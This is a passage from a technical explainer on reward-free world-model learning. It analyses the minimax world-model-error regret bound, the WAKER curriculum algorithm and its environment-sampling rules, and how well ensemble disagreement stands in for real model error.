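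The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, whereas regret compares two policies in one world. Write π* for the policy that is best in reality and π̂* for the one that is best inside the model. The regret is *V*(π*) − *V*(π̂*). Since π̂* is the best policy inside the model, V̂(π̂*) − V̂(π*) cannot be negative, and adding it to the regret can only produce a larger number. After rearranging,

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat{V}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{V}(\hat{\pi}^*) - V(\hat{\pi}^*)\big]$$

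Each bracket now contains a single policy. The first is the amount by which the model underestimates the policy that is best in reality, and the second is the amount by which it overestimates the policy that is best in the model. Suppose the first policy earns 80 in reality and 70 in the model, while the second earns 60 in reality and 75 in the model. The regret is 80 − 60 = 20, and the two brackets add up to (80 − 70) + (75 − 60) = 25.

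Applying the lemma to each bracket limits the regret by the model's expected error under two distributions, *d*(π*) and *d*(π̂*). Both depend on the reward function, which nobody knows during exploration. Rigter and colleagues therefore define an exploration policy for each environment as the policy that meets the largest expected error inside the model:

$$\pi^{\text{expl}}_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi)}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\hat{T}(\cdot|z,a),\, T(\cdot|z,a)\big)\Big]$$

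No task policy can meet a larger expected error than this one, so its distribution can replace both of the others. The result holds for every reward function:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R},\, \theta,\, R) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta)}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\hat{T}(\cdot|z,a),\, T(\cdot|z,a)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation on the right is the world model error of environment θ. The factor in front of it is the same for every environment, so making the largest world model error as small as possible also lowers the ceiling on worst-case regret as far as possible. Rigter and colleagues call this the minimax world model error problem:

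$$T^* = \arg\min_{\hat{T}} \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \text{WorldModelError}(\hat{T}, \theta)$$

It contains no reward function, so a program can work on it before anyone has chosen a task.

### How small the error has to be

At γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1−γ)² is 39,600 and regret cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the expected error is below about 0.0025. With the shorter horizon at γ = 0.9, the factor is 360, regret cannot exceed 10, and the threshold rises to about 0.028.

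Part of this strictness is avoidable, because the 2 in the lemma is unnecessary. The difference between two expectations is at most the width of the range of values times the total variation distance. Rewards are never negative, so values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), and the width is 1/(1−γ). The proof instead bounds the bracket in the lemma using twice the largest value of *V*<sup>π</sup>, which would be right if values could be as low as −1/(1−γ). Removing the 2 reduces the factor in the regret bound to 2γ/(1−γ)².

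The usual textbook form of the lemma agrees with this correction. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it as γε/(2(1−γ)²), where ε is the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible regret | Published factor | Error below which it is informative | Halved factor | Error below which it is informative |
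|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 0.028 | 180 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1,520 | 0.013 | 760 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600 | 0.0025 | 19,800 | 0.0051 |

Lobel and Parr also show that the lemma becomes very loose when errors are large. Its proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total is more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. If the total variation distance is at most ε in every state, and the model's rewards are correct, the gap in value is at most

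$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 49.7, compared with 99 from the halved lemma and 198 from the published one. A two-state example reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound of this kind exists.

Their improvement doesn't carry over to the minimax world model error problem, which uses the average error along a policy's path and sets no limit on the error in any one state. For averages, the halved bound is the best possible, as a small example shows. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the right door leads to a room that gives none. The model predicts that either door leads to either room with equal probability, and it is otherwise perfect. Both doors have the same value in the model, so a policy that takes the right door is optimal there,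 and with γ = 0.99 its regret is 99. The model's error is 0.5 at the first step, which has 1% of the total weight, and zero afterward, so the expected error is 0.005 whichever door the agent takes. The halved bound is 19,800 × 0.005 = 99, which equals the regret.

This model gives no information about the only decision that matters, yet its expected error is just half a percent because averaging spreads that one mistake over roughly a hundred steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) raises the same objection to training simulators for average accuracy, since a policy can learn to visit the one transition that the simulator gets wrong.

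The bound is therefore of little use for certifying a trained robot. Even with the halved factor, guaranteeing a regret of at most a tenth of the maximum at γ = 0.99 would require an expected error of about 0.0005. Rigter and colleagues report how well their models predict images, but this measure cannot be converted into total variation distance, so we can't tell how close their models come to that error. They present the bound as motivation for their algorithm, and it serves that purpose because reducing the largest error lowers the upper limit on regret for all future tasks.

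### An upper bound, not an equivalence

Rigter and colleagues write in their paper's introduction that minimizing worst-case regret is equivalent to minimizing worst-case model error. In their later analysis and conference slides, they describe the error as an upper bound on regret, and their proof supports only this weaker claim. A perfect model minimizes both, but among imperfect models, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not have the smallest worst-case regret.

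An agent might look at the weather each day and decide whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. If the reward depends only on the current weather and the current choice, the agent can choose optimally without a forecast. A model that predicts tomorrow's weather completely wrongly, but correctly treats it as independent of the umbrella, still produces an optimal policy for every such reward function, so the model error can be as high as 1 while the regret is 0.

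This matters because a curriculum has to rank environments. Suppose the family also includes an environment where actions do have consequences and the model is moderately wrong. A curriculum that minimizes the largest error would collect data on the weather, where more data doesn't improve control, while one that minimizes the largest regret would collect data in the other environment. In general, the environment with the highest error has the highest upper bound on regret, but not necessarily the highest regret.

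A partial converse does exist. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and try to reach it, where a goal can consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Suppose the agent's success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable rate. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

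$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer gives the agent goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. With goals of up to 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is off by at most 0.075. An agent this capable must therefore have accurate information about its environment, however it was trained.

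The umbrella carrier does not contradict this theorem. A long goal can depend on what the agent did at the start, so it can work as a bet on future weather, and choosing well between bets requires a forecast. A reward function that depends only on the present state and action cannot express such a bet unless the state keeps a record of it. Similarly, Richens and colleagues find that even an optimal agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Their results also cover only finite environments that the agent observes fully, unlike the environment of a robot working from camera images.

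Good performance on every goal is a strong requirement. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents do better on some goals than on others, so it certifies one transition at a time, using only goals that isolate that transition. For a world model of many terrains, this suggests that good control on gentle ground is weak evidence that the model captures the dynamics on ridges.

### What it costs to prepare for every reward

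Because any reward function may follow, the second assumption requires the encoder to preserve everything that some reward might depend on.

Dann and colleagues illustrate the cost with a television that shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static gives every policy its correct return on a task that has nothing to do with the television. Judged by how well it reproduces whole sequences of observations, however, it is a poor simulator, and a learner of limited capacity may fit the irrelevant detail at the expense of dynamics that matter. Their alternative requires a known reward function. It seeks the simulator M̂ that minimizes the largest gap in value,

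$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \; |V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})|$$

where *M* is the real environment. This objective ignores the static, but a trainer who does not know the task cannot compute it.

The amount of data the reward-free approach needs is clearest in small, finite environments. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent explores an environment with *S* states and *A* actions in episodes of *H* steps, and afterward has to produce policies within ε of the best for any number of reward functions. On the order of *S*²*A*/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of *H* and logarithmic terms, are enough, and no method can succeed in general with fewer than about *S*²*AH*²/ε². A full table of transition probabilities has *S*²*A* entries, so the number of episodes needed grows with the size of the table and roughly quadruples when the number of states doubles. After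 this, the agent never has to explore again. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes that this is useful in practice because designers write reward functions by hand and may have to try several before the agent behaves as they intended.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) also uses an error-seeking explorer, whose reward during the exploration phase is its own uncertainty about each state and action. In all three of these works, the agent explores a single environment, so it doesn't have to choose which environment to visit next.

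Dann and colleagues come closest to the argument of Rigter and colleagues, with a different measure of error. Total variation distance is harsh in continuous spaces. If the model predicts that a foot will land at 10.0 centimeters and it lands at 10.1, with no noise in either case, the distance is 1, just as it would be for a prediction of 50. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it treats the first prediction as nearly right. Dann and colleagues define an imaginary task in the real environment whose reward at each step is the simulator's Wasserstein error there. If *V*\*<sub>err</sub> is the highest discounted return any policy can earn on that task, then

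$$\max_{\pi} \; |V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})| \;\le\; \gamma\, L_v\, V^*_{\text{err}}$$

The constant *L<sub>v</sub>* measures how sharply a policy's value can change between neighboring states. On smooth problems it may be far smaller than the 1/(1−γ) it replaces, but it could be very large near the edge of a drop, where a centimeter can determine whether the agent falls.

The experiments covered five simulated control problems, starting from data with few examples of the hardest dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits. Directing new data to high-error regions cut the prediction error in those hard regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with ordinary training on the initial data. On a pendulum, the hard-region error fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, which can happen when training targets the worst case instead of the average.

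In a second experiment, on four control tasks, policies trained entirely inside the resulting simulators came close to the best possible real performance. A baseline that collected data by pursuing the task reward failed on three of the four. The baseline also used a different loss function to train its simulator, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the choice of data.

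The regret bound doesn't show whether repeatedly sampling where the error is high lowers the worst error. Dann and colleagues study this question by modeling training as a game between a simulator that reduces the error and a sampler that chooses where the error is high, with a penalty if the sampler moves too far from a fixed distribution. If both sides use learning rules whose average regret shrinks to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. With this penalty, the sampler's best response gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its error, as WAKER's rule for choosing environments does. But the sampler in the theorem chooses states and actions within one environment, and the proof treats the error as a convex function of the predicted probabilities. The error isn't convex in the weights of a neural network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a system like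 WAKER converges.

### From the ideal policy to the deployed one

In the bound, π* and π̂* are both specific to one θ, so the agent effectively knows which environment it is in. A real robot lacks this information. In practice, Rigter and colleagues train one policy across the whole latent space, and it has to infer θ.

The two T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues look identical but have their goals on opposite sides. In the reward-free problem, an exact model of each maze gives zero regret, because a policy made for that maze goes straight to its goal. A single policy used for both mazes has a worst-case regret of at least 1.

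The second assumption also fails in this example. The agent has the same history in both mazes, so the encoder produces the same latent state, and a single function *T* cannot map a left turn to the goal in one maze and to a dead end in the other. If the exact dynamics could differ between mazes, one shared model could at best predict even odds at the junction. This would leave an error of 0.5 in at least one maze, which more data would not remove. The problem is probably milder on rough terrain, where a few steps reveal much about the slope, but the robot still starts each episode without that information.

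Other departures from the assumptions weaken the bound less. If training inside the model produces a policy that falls short of the model's optimum by some amount, the same proof works with that amount added to the regret bound. Errors in the reward predictor also add up more slowly than errors in the dynamics. In the version of the lemma that Lobel and Parr start from, a reward error of at most ε<sub>R</sub> at every step adds ε<sub>R</sub>/(1−γ) to the gap in value, which has one factor of 1/(1−γ) instead of the two for dynamics errors. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 would raise the regret bound by 2 points out of a possible 100.

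A poor exploration policy is more serious, because the last step of the proof depends on finding the largest expected error. If the explorer never gets the walking robot onto its feet, it only samples errors for a robot lying on the ground. The measured error may then be small even though a running policy would produce a large one, and the bound no longer applies to running. Rigter and colleagues list this dependence on the exploration policy as a limitation that could make their approach hard to scale to more complex environments. Even with an ideal explorer, computing the error directly would require the exact dynamics *T*, so WAKER estimates it from the disagreement among several learned dynamics networks.

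## The WAKER algorithm, step by step

WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness) keeps a running estimate of the world model's error in each environment it has visited and collects more data where the estimate is high. Rigter and colleagues assembled most of it from existing parts. The world model is DreamerV2, an open-source system that learns from images, and the exploration policy comes from Plan2Explore. The new part is the rule that chooses the next environment.

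### One cycle

WAKER maintains two buffers. The data buffer holds every trajectory collected so far, along with the environment parameters θ it came from. The error buffer holds one number for each θ, the current estimate of the model's error there.

1. **Choose θ.** With probability 0.2, WAKER draws θ by domain randomization, as it also does in the first cycle, when there is no data yet. Otherwise it picks one of the environments already in the error buffer, favoring those with high estimated error.
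2. **Collect.** The exploration policy controls the robot in that environment for one episode.
3. **Store.** The trajectory goes into the data buffer.
4. **Train the world model.** The training batches come from the whole buffer, so they mix old and new environments.
5. **Imagine.** The encoder turns stored steps into latent states. From each one, the exploration policy acts for 15 steps inside the world model.
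6. **Update.** The disagreement among the ensemble's predictions along each imagined rollout gives a new error reading for the θ where the rollout began. The same rollouts train the exploration policy.

The system makes one training update for every eight steps the robot takes in the environment. Each update uses 16 stored segments of 50 steps, which provide 800 starting points. The system imagines 15 steps from each starting point, for a total of 12,000 imagined steps per update, or 1,500 for each real step. A walking-robot run of 7.4 million real steps involves 925,000 updates, which took six days on one graphics processor.

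WAKER takes its readings from imagined rollouts, so it can revise its estimate for a terrain without sending the robot back there. Each rollout starts from a latent state that encodes the robot's experience on a particular terrain, so it counts toward that terrain's θ.

### Exploring within an environment

The curriculum selects the environment the robot is placed in, but how useful the data is also depends on the actions the exploration policy takes there. A robot that lies still on a steep slope collects little useful data, even if the slope was a good choice.

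*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, a method for exploring a single environment without rewards. Some earlier curiosity methods rewarded an agent for reaching states that its model had predicted badly. But the agent can find out that a prediction was wrong only after reaching the state. By then the state is in the training data, and going back there may teach the model nothing new.

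Plan2Explore trains its policy inside the world model, where the reward for each imagined step is the ensemble's disagreement about what comes next. The policy can therefore head for places the robot has never been. To test whether this mattered, Sekar and colleagues ran a version that could plan at most one step beyond the stored states, and it performed worse than the full method.

The exploration policy is an actor-critic, a pair of networks in which the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts total future reward. The reward is disagreement among the ensemble's networks, so the critic lets the policy act to reach uncertain states more than 15 steps ahead. Once the robot has visited a region and the ensemble's networks have trained on the data, their predictions converge, the reward falls and the policy explores elsewhere.

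WAKER trains one exploration policy for all environments, although the proof of the regret bound uses a separate policy for each. Rigter and colleagues also ran WAKER with random actions in place of Plan2Explore, so only the choice of environment directed the data collection.

### Measuring disagreement

The ensemble consists of 10 small networks that start from different random weights. Each one takes a latent state *z* and an action *a* and predicts the mean of the next latent state, μ<sub>i</sub>. For each number in the latent state, the disagreement is the variance of the *N* predictions around their average μ̄:

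$$D(z,a) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mu_i(z,a) - \bar{\mu}(z,a)\big)^2$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only three networks. On flat ground they predict 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 for one of these numbers, and on a ridge they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance is 0.0004 on flat ground and 0.09 on the ridge. The estimated error of an environment is the average disagreement along the imagined rollouts that start from its stored data:

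$$\text{WorldModelError}(\hat{T}, \theta) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta)}\big[D(z,a)\big]$$

Sekar and colleagues justify the use of variance through information gain, the amount that the next observation is expected to reveal about the correct network weights *w*. With *H* for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and *x* for the quantity that the networks predict,

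$$\text{Information gain} = H(x \mid z, a) - H(x \mid w, z, a)$$

The term *H*(*x* | *z*, *a*) is the total uncertainty about the prediction. Subtracting *H*(*x* | *w*, *z*, *a*), the aleatoric uncertainty that would remain even if the correct weights were known, leaves the epistemic uncertainty. The networks all assume the same fixed spread around their predicted means, so the subtracted term is constant. Maximizing information gain then amounts to maximizing the total uncertainty, which grows as the means move apart. The total has no closed form that a policy could easily be trained on, so Sekar and colleagues approximate it with the variance of the means.

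The five networks in their version predicted features of the next image. In the DreamerV2 codebase, the ensemble predicts only part of the next latent state. That state has a deterministic part, which the recurrent network computes, and a stochastic part, which the model samples. Rigter and colleagues changed the code to make each network predict both parts, because the error in their regret bound covers the whole latent state.

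### How WAKER-M chooses an environment

The two versions of WAKER differ only in how they turn error readings into sampling probabilities. WAKER-M uses the size of the error. Single readings are noisy, so it keeps a moving average ē<sub>θ</sub> for each environment and updates it with every new reading *e*<sub>θ</sub>:

$$\bar{e}_\theta \leftarrow 0.9999\,\bar{e}_\theta + 0.0001\,e_\theta$$

Each new reading therefore has a weight of 1/10,000, and an old average loses half its influence after about 6,900 new readings.

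WAKER-M next standardizes the averages. It subtracts their mean *m* across all environments in the buffer and divides by their standard deviation *s*. A Boltzmann distribution, which gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its score, converts the results into probabilities:

$$x_\theta = \frac{\bar{e}_\theta - m}{s}, \qquad P(\theta) = \frac{\exp(x_\theta/\eta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \exp(x_{\theta'}/\eta)}$$

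The temperature η controls how strong the preference is. WAKER-M uses η = 1, so an environment whose error is one standard deviation above the mean comes up about 2.7 times as often as an average one.

For example, if a family has four environments with errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.23, the mean error is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.049. The last column below includes the 20% of episodes that WAKER draws uniformly.

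| Smoothed error | Standardized error | Boltzmann probability | Probability after uniform mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.01 | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.12 | −0.61 | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| 0.23 | 1.62 | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Without standardization, the same errors would give probabilities of 24%, 24%, 25% and 27%, so sampling would be almost uniform. The trainer would also have to find a new temperature for every domain, because the size of the disagreement depends on the scale of the latent state. Standardization makes this tuning mostly unnecessary.

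It also means that WAKER-M's preference does not weaken as the model improves. If further training halves every error, to 0.05, 0.06, 0.075 and 0.115, the mean and the standard deviation halve too, so the standardized errors and the probabilities stay the same. Errors of 0.0100, 0.0102, 0.0105 and 0.0113 would also give the same probabilities, even though the model would be almost equally accurate everywhere. The probabilities change only when one environment's error changes relative to the others. In the walking-robot runs, WAKER-M sampled terrain almost evenly for the first 300,000 steps and then favored high, closely spaced bumps for the rest of training.

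This insensitivity to scale suits the minimax objective, which targets the largest error, however small. But it also means WAKER-M can't detect when the remaining differences are too small to matter.

When Rigter and colleagues trained a single world model on two very different domains, they standardized each domain's errors separately before combining them, because the scale of the disagreement differed between the two. One domain was the walking robot. The other was Clean Up, in which a robot pushes green and blue blocks into goal areas and the environments vary in arena size, number of blocks and block colors. Separate standardization gives both domains an average score of zero, so WAKER-M can't prioritize one just because the model predicts all of it worse.

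Rigter and colleagues did not tune the 20% share of uniform sampling. For the temperature, they tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which in the example above would give the worst environment Boltzmann probabilities of 95%, 72% and 57%. They ran each setting twice for five million steps in Clean Up and kept the one with the best worst-tenth score on a task called sort. Data collection uses no rewards, but they chose the temperature using a task that is also in the final tests, which could slightly inflate the Clean Up results. They reused the same temperatures in the walking-robot experiments without further tuning.

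### How WAKER-R chooses an environment

WAKER-R favors environments where the error is falling fastest, on the reasoning that an error which stays high despite new data may be noise. After every 10,000 steps in the environment, it subtracts each smoothed error from its value at the previous check. Because the smoothed errors change slowly, it smooths these differences as well:

$$\Delta_\theta = \bar{e}_\theta^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{e}_\theta^{\,\text{new}}, \qquad \bar{\Delta}_\theta \leftarrow 0.95\,\bar{\Delta}_\theta + 0.05\,\Delta_\theta$$

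It then divides each environment's smoothed fall in error by the mean absolute fall across environments and uses the result as that environment's score in the Boltzmann distribution, with η = 0.5. An environment whose error is rising has a negative score.

Suppose the errors in four environments are falling by 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 per interval. The mean absolute fall is 0.002, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the Boltzmann probabilities are 4%, 4%, 11% and 81%.

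WAKER-R doesn't subtract the mean or divide by the standard deviation because Rigter and colleagues wanted it to sample evenly when the model is improving at a similar rate in every environment. If the falls were 0.0019, 0.0020, 0.0020 and 0.0021, WAKER-R's probabilities would all be between 22% and 28%. Standardizing the same four numbers as WAKER-M does, at temperature 1, would give the last environment a probability of 65% and the first 4%.

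However, dividing by the mean absolute fall amplifies noise late in training. Once the model has stopped improving, the falls are small random fluctuations around zero, and the division scales them up to an average size of 1. WAKER-R may then sample some environments much more often than others for no good reason.

The two versions produced different curricula in the same domains. With the walking robot, WAKER-R sampled terrain roughly evenly for the first two million steps and favored steeper terrain between two and five million, presumably because the model had already learned the gentle terrain. In Clean Up, WAKER-R started with the largest arenas and the most blocks, then sampled more evenly. Unlike many curricula, WAKER-R's don't always move from easy environments to hard ones. Rigter and colleagues found that WAKER-M generally produced the more robust policies.

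### Training a policy for a task without new data

Once exploration ends, Rigter and colleagues train task policies using Sekar and colleagues' procedure. They label the stored steps with rewards, fit a reward predictor, and train the policies in imagination.

In Clean Up, the sort task rewards the robot for moving each block to the goal of its own color, and sort-reverse rewards moving each block to the goal of the opposite color. A stored step in which the robot pushes a green block toward the green goal earns a reward under sort but not under sort-reverse, so the same data can serve both tasks. The data must include whatever the reward depends on. For example, a reward for speed requires a record of the robot's speed.

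The task policy is trained in the same way as the exploration policy, except that it maximizes predicted reward instead of disagreement. Sekar and colleagues also describe an optional last step in which the agent collects some episodes of the task and keeps learning. Rigter and colleagues omit this step, so their results depend entirely on the data from the exploration phase.

An experiment by Sekar and colleagues illustrates why it helps to collect data without a task in mind. They used a simulated running animal called the cheetah to compare Plan2Explore with Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV2. Dreamer collected its data while learning to run forward. Policies trained from that data ran forward well, but they did about as badly as policies trained from random data at running backward and flipping in either direction. Policies trained from Plan2Explore's data did well on all four tasks.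 The comparison used three training runs per method. It covered one body in one environment, so it shows the benefit of exploring a range of movements but not a range of terrains.

The choice of environments also affects where the task policy practices, because the imagined rollouts start from stored states. A task policy trained on WAKER-M's data practices more on steep ground than one trained on uniformly sampled data. If it then walks better there, the cause could be the extra practice, a more accurate model, or both.

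### Comparison with PAIRED and level replay

WAKER keeps the general structure of the reward-based curricula but replaces the parts that depend on a task. The table compares it with PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, and the original prioritized level replay (PLR), by Jiang and colleagues.

| | PAIRED | PLR | WAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the environment | A trained generator network | A fixed sampling formula | A fixed sampling formula |
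| Score | Antagonist's best return minus protagonist's average return | Average size of the advantage estimate | Ensemble disagreement, or its rate of fall |
| Buffer of environments | None | Levels played, with latest scores and when last played | Values of θ visited, with smoothed scores |
| Source of new environments | The generator | Random sampling | Domain randomization in 20% of episodes |
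| When a score is updated | When both agents play a new level | When the agent plays the level again | When the model trains on stored data from that θ |

WAKER replaces PAIRED's two agents with ten networks and compares their predictions from the same latent state. This comparison needs no reward. But PAIRED, unlike WAKER, has a generator that can learn to build environments that random sampling would almost never produce.

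WAKER is closer to PLR, but PLR uses only the ranking of the scores, whereas WAKER-M also uses the distances between them. With a temperature of 1, PLR's score distribution would give the four environments in the earlier example probabilities of 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%. If the highest error fell from 0.23 to 0.16, the ranking would not change, so neither would these probabilities. WAKER-M would lower that environment's Boltzmann probability from 72% to 52% and raise that of the environment with the second-highest error, 0.15, from 14% to 34%. Using the distances lets WAKER-M divide its sampling more evenly when the highest errors are close, but it also makes the probabilities more sensitive to a single inflated estimate.

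WAKER updates the scores of both old and new environments by replaying stored trajectories through the latest version of the model. Unlike PLR, it has no rule for returning to environments whose scores are out of date.

WAKER's training data also changes more slowly than PLR's when the sampling probabilities change, because its world model trains on everything in the data buffer. PLR's agent learns from fresh experience and then discards it, so new probabilities immediately change what it trains on. For example, after two million steps of uniform sampling, about 2% of the walking robot's data in WAKER would come from the steepest corner of the parameter range. Spending half of the next million steps there would raise that share to only about 18%.

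### Limits of the design

The error buffer treats every θ as a separate entry, so a high error on one steep slope does not raise the estimate for a slightly different slope. Only uniform sampling can select a terrain that WAKER has never visited.

This works well in Clean Up, where the arena sizes, block counts and colors allow only 35 combinations. The walking robot's terrain parameters are continuous, so practically every uniform draw adds a new entry. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in the experiments of Sekar and colleagues, a full run has about 7,400 episodes, and about 1,500 of them introduce a new terrain. Only about 33 of those terrains would be in the steepest corner, and WAKER has to reuse them whenever it collects more data there. That may be enough with two parameters, but the four-legged robot experiments of Gilewicz and colleagues have eight. The region where all eight are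 in their top fifth makes up less than three millionths of the range, so 1,500 random draws would almost certainly miss it.

Rigter and colleagues plan to replace the buffer with a learned function that estimates uncertainty for any θ, including values that WAKER has never tried. Editing high-scoring environments, as ACCEL does, would be another way to find new ones and would not require a reward either.

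The heavy smoothing also makes WAKER slow to correct its error estimate for an environment with little stored data, because that environment gets few new error readings. Suppose the robot has visited a terrain once, for 1,000 of the five million steps collected so far. If WAKER samples the data buffer evenly and counts each imagined rollout as one reading, the old estimate for that terrain will take about 350,000 more steps to lose half its weight. An estimate that starts too low can therefore stay too low for a long time, and WAKER will seldom return to the terrain to correct it because the estimate is low.

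A poor exploration policy can also mislead the curriculum by making the measured error too small. If the policy never gets the robot upright on steep ground, the estimated error there may be low, and WAKER will then send the robot elsewhere. Choosing environments more carefully can't fix this, because the missing data depends on what the robot does after it arrives. Rigter and colleagues propose adding training on the actual task after the reward-free phase, which would let the robot collect some of the data that exploration missed.

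## How well estimated error stands in for regret

WAKER aims for low regret but never measures it. Rigter and colleagues replace regret with an upper bound, then replace that bound with the world model's true error, and finally replace the true error with the disagreement within an ensemble. Each replacement can change how the environments are ranked, and therefore where the robot collects its data.

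Replacing the bound with the true error is the safest of these steps, because the bound is the error multiplied by the same constant everywhere, so both give the same ranking. This holds only if the error is averaged along the path of the policy that finds the largest errors, but WAKER uses whatever path its learned explorer takes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, prove a result that shows how much this can matter. They compare a policy's usual path with its path after a disturbance, but the same argument works for an explorer and a task policy. If the task policy visits no state and action more than κ times as often as the explorer does, then

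$$\mathbb{E}_{d(\pi^{\text{task}})}[\text{error}] \;\le\; \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{d(\pi^{\text{expl}})}[\text{error}]$$

Suppose the explorer spends 2% of its time running, and the task policy runs all the time. Then κ is at least 50, and the error while running could be 0.05 even if the measured error is only 0.001. If the explorer never runs, the measured error puts no limit on the error while running.

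### Networks that agree and are wrong

Ensemble disagreement can miss an error completely. Let *y* be the true mean of one number in the next latent state, and μ<sub>i</sub> the prediction of network *i*, with average μ̄. The average squared error of the *N* networks splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i - y)^2 \;=\; (\bar{\mu} - y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

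The last term is the disagreement, except that it divides by *N* instead of *N* − 1. The term before it is the error the networks share, and disagreement contains no information about it. If three networks predict 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 and the true value is 0.9, the shared error is 0.16 and the disagreement is less than 0.001.

WAKER's ten networks are likely to share errors because they have the same design and learn from the same data, although they start from different random weights. If the robot has encountered only gentle slopes, all ten may extend the same smooth trend to steeper ones and predict that its feet will hold, even if feet abruptly lose their grip above a certain steepness. The networks also share an encoder. If it produces the same latent state for wet and dry ground, every network receives the same input for both, and with enough data they will all converge on the same average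 of the two outcomes. Chen and colleagues use a bootstrapped ensemble, whose members learn from different random resamples of the data. This adds some variety but removes neither problem.

Disagreement also compares only the means of the networks' predicted distributions, while total variation distance, the error measure in the regret bound, compares whole distributions. Suppose a foot slides to the left or right of a rock with equal probability, and every network predicts that it will land in the middle. The predicted means all equal the true mean, so the disagreement is zero, but the predicted and true distributions barely overlap, so the total variation distance is close to 1.

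Disagreement is in one respect a more sensible measure than total variation distance, because a near miss adds little to variance but can add a lot to total variation distance. But no fixed formula converts variance into total variation distance, so a measured disagreement can't be used in the regret bound.

### Testing disagreement against real errors

Rigter and colleagues have indirect evidence that disagreement identifies real errors. They ran competent task policies in random environments and measured how well the world model predicted the images on the worst 10% of trajectories. They report results for two domains, a one-legged hopping robot on rough terrain and a version of Clean Up with a car. In both, the worst errors were lower with WAKER, which collects data where disagreement is high, than with domain randomization. They didn't compare disagreement with error in each environment,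 though, and a curriculum that favored complex environments might have had the same effect.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison while developing RECON, a method that teaches a robot to imitate an expert's recorded demonstrations. RECON's main policy performs the task and avoids states where the ensemble disagrees. A separate explorer collects part of the data and earns a bonus for reaching such states. RECON scales this bonus by how well the main policy could return to expert-like behavior from the state reached.

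In the PointMaze navigation task, Chen and colleagues grouped held-out locations by their distance from the expert's path and ranked them by disagreement. They then had the model predict 15 steps ahead without new observations, and measured how far its latent states drifted from those inferred from the real observations. Close to the expert's path, higher disagreement generally went with higher error. Farther away, the relationship was weaker, and error did not rise steadily with disagreement. They attribute this to sparse data and to small errors that build up over the 15 steps. They conclude that disagreement is usable for ranking but is not a calibrated estimate of error.

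This pattern is discouraging for a curriculum, because the estimate matters most in environments with little data, where it was least reliable. WAKER may do somewhat better than the maze results imply, since it averages disagreement over many states in each environment, which cancels random noise but not errors that all the networks share.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method in which the cautious main policy collects all the data. The comparison gives another way to check whether disagreement tracks error. If it does, disagreement and error should change together when the data changes. The errors below are 15-step prediction errors on expert trajectories.

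| Task | Error with CMIL | Change with RECON | Disagreement with CMIL (thousandths) | Change with RECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.229 | −20% | 2.8 | 0% |
| Walker | 0.608 | −17% | 8.3 | −4% |
| Drawer | 1.537 | −21% | 4.0 | −18% |
| Faucet | 0.774 | −7% | 3.1 | +3% |
| Handle | 1.072 | −24% | 3.1 | −10% |
| Hammer | 0.933 | 0% | 3.2 | −8% |
| U-Maze | 7.049 | 0% | 8.1 | −5% |
| PointMaze | 0.054 | −38% | 11.9 | −45% |

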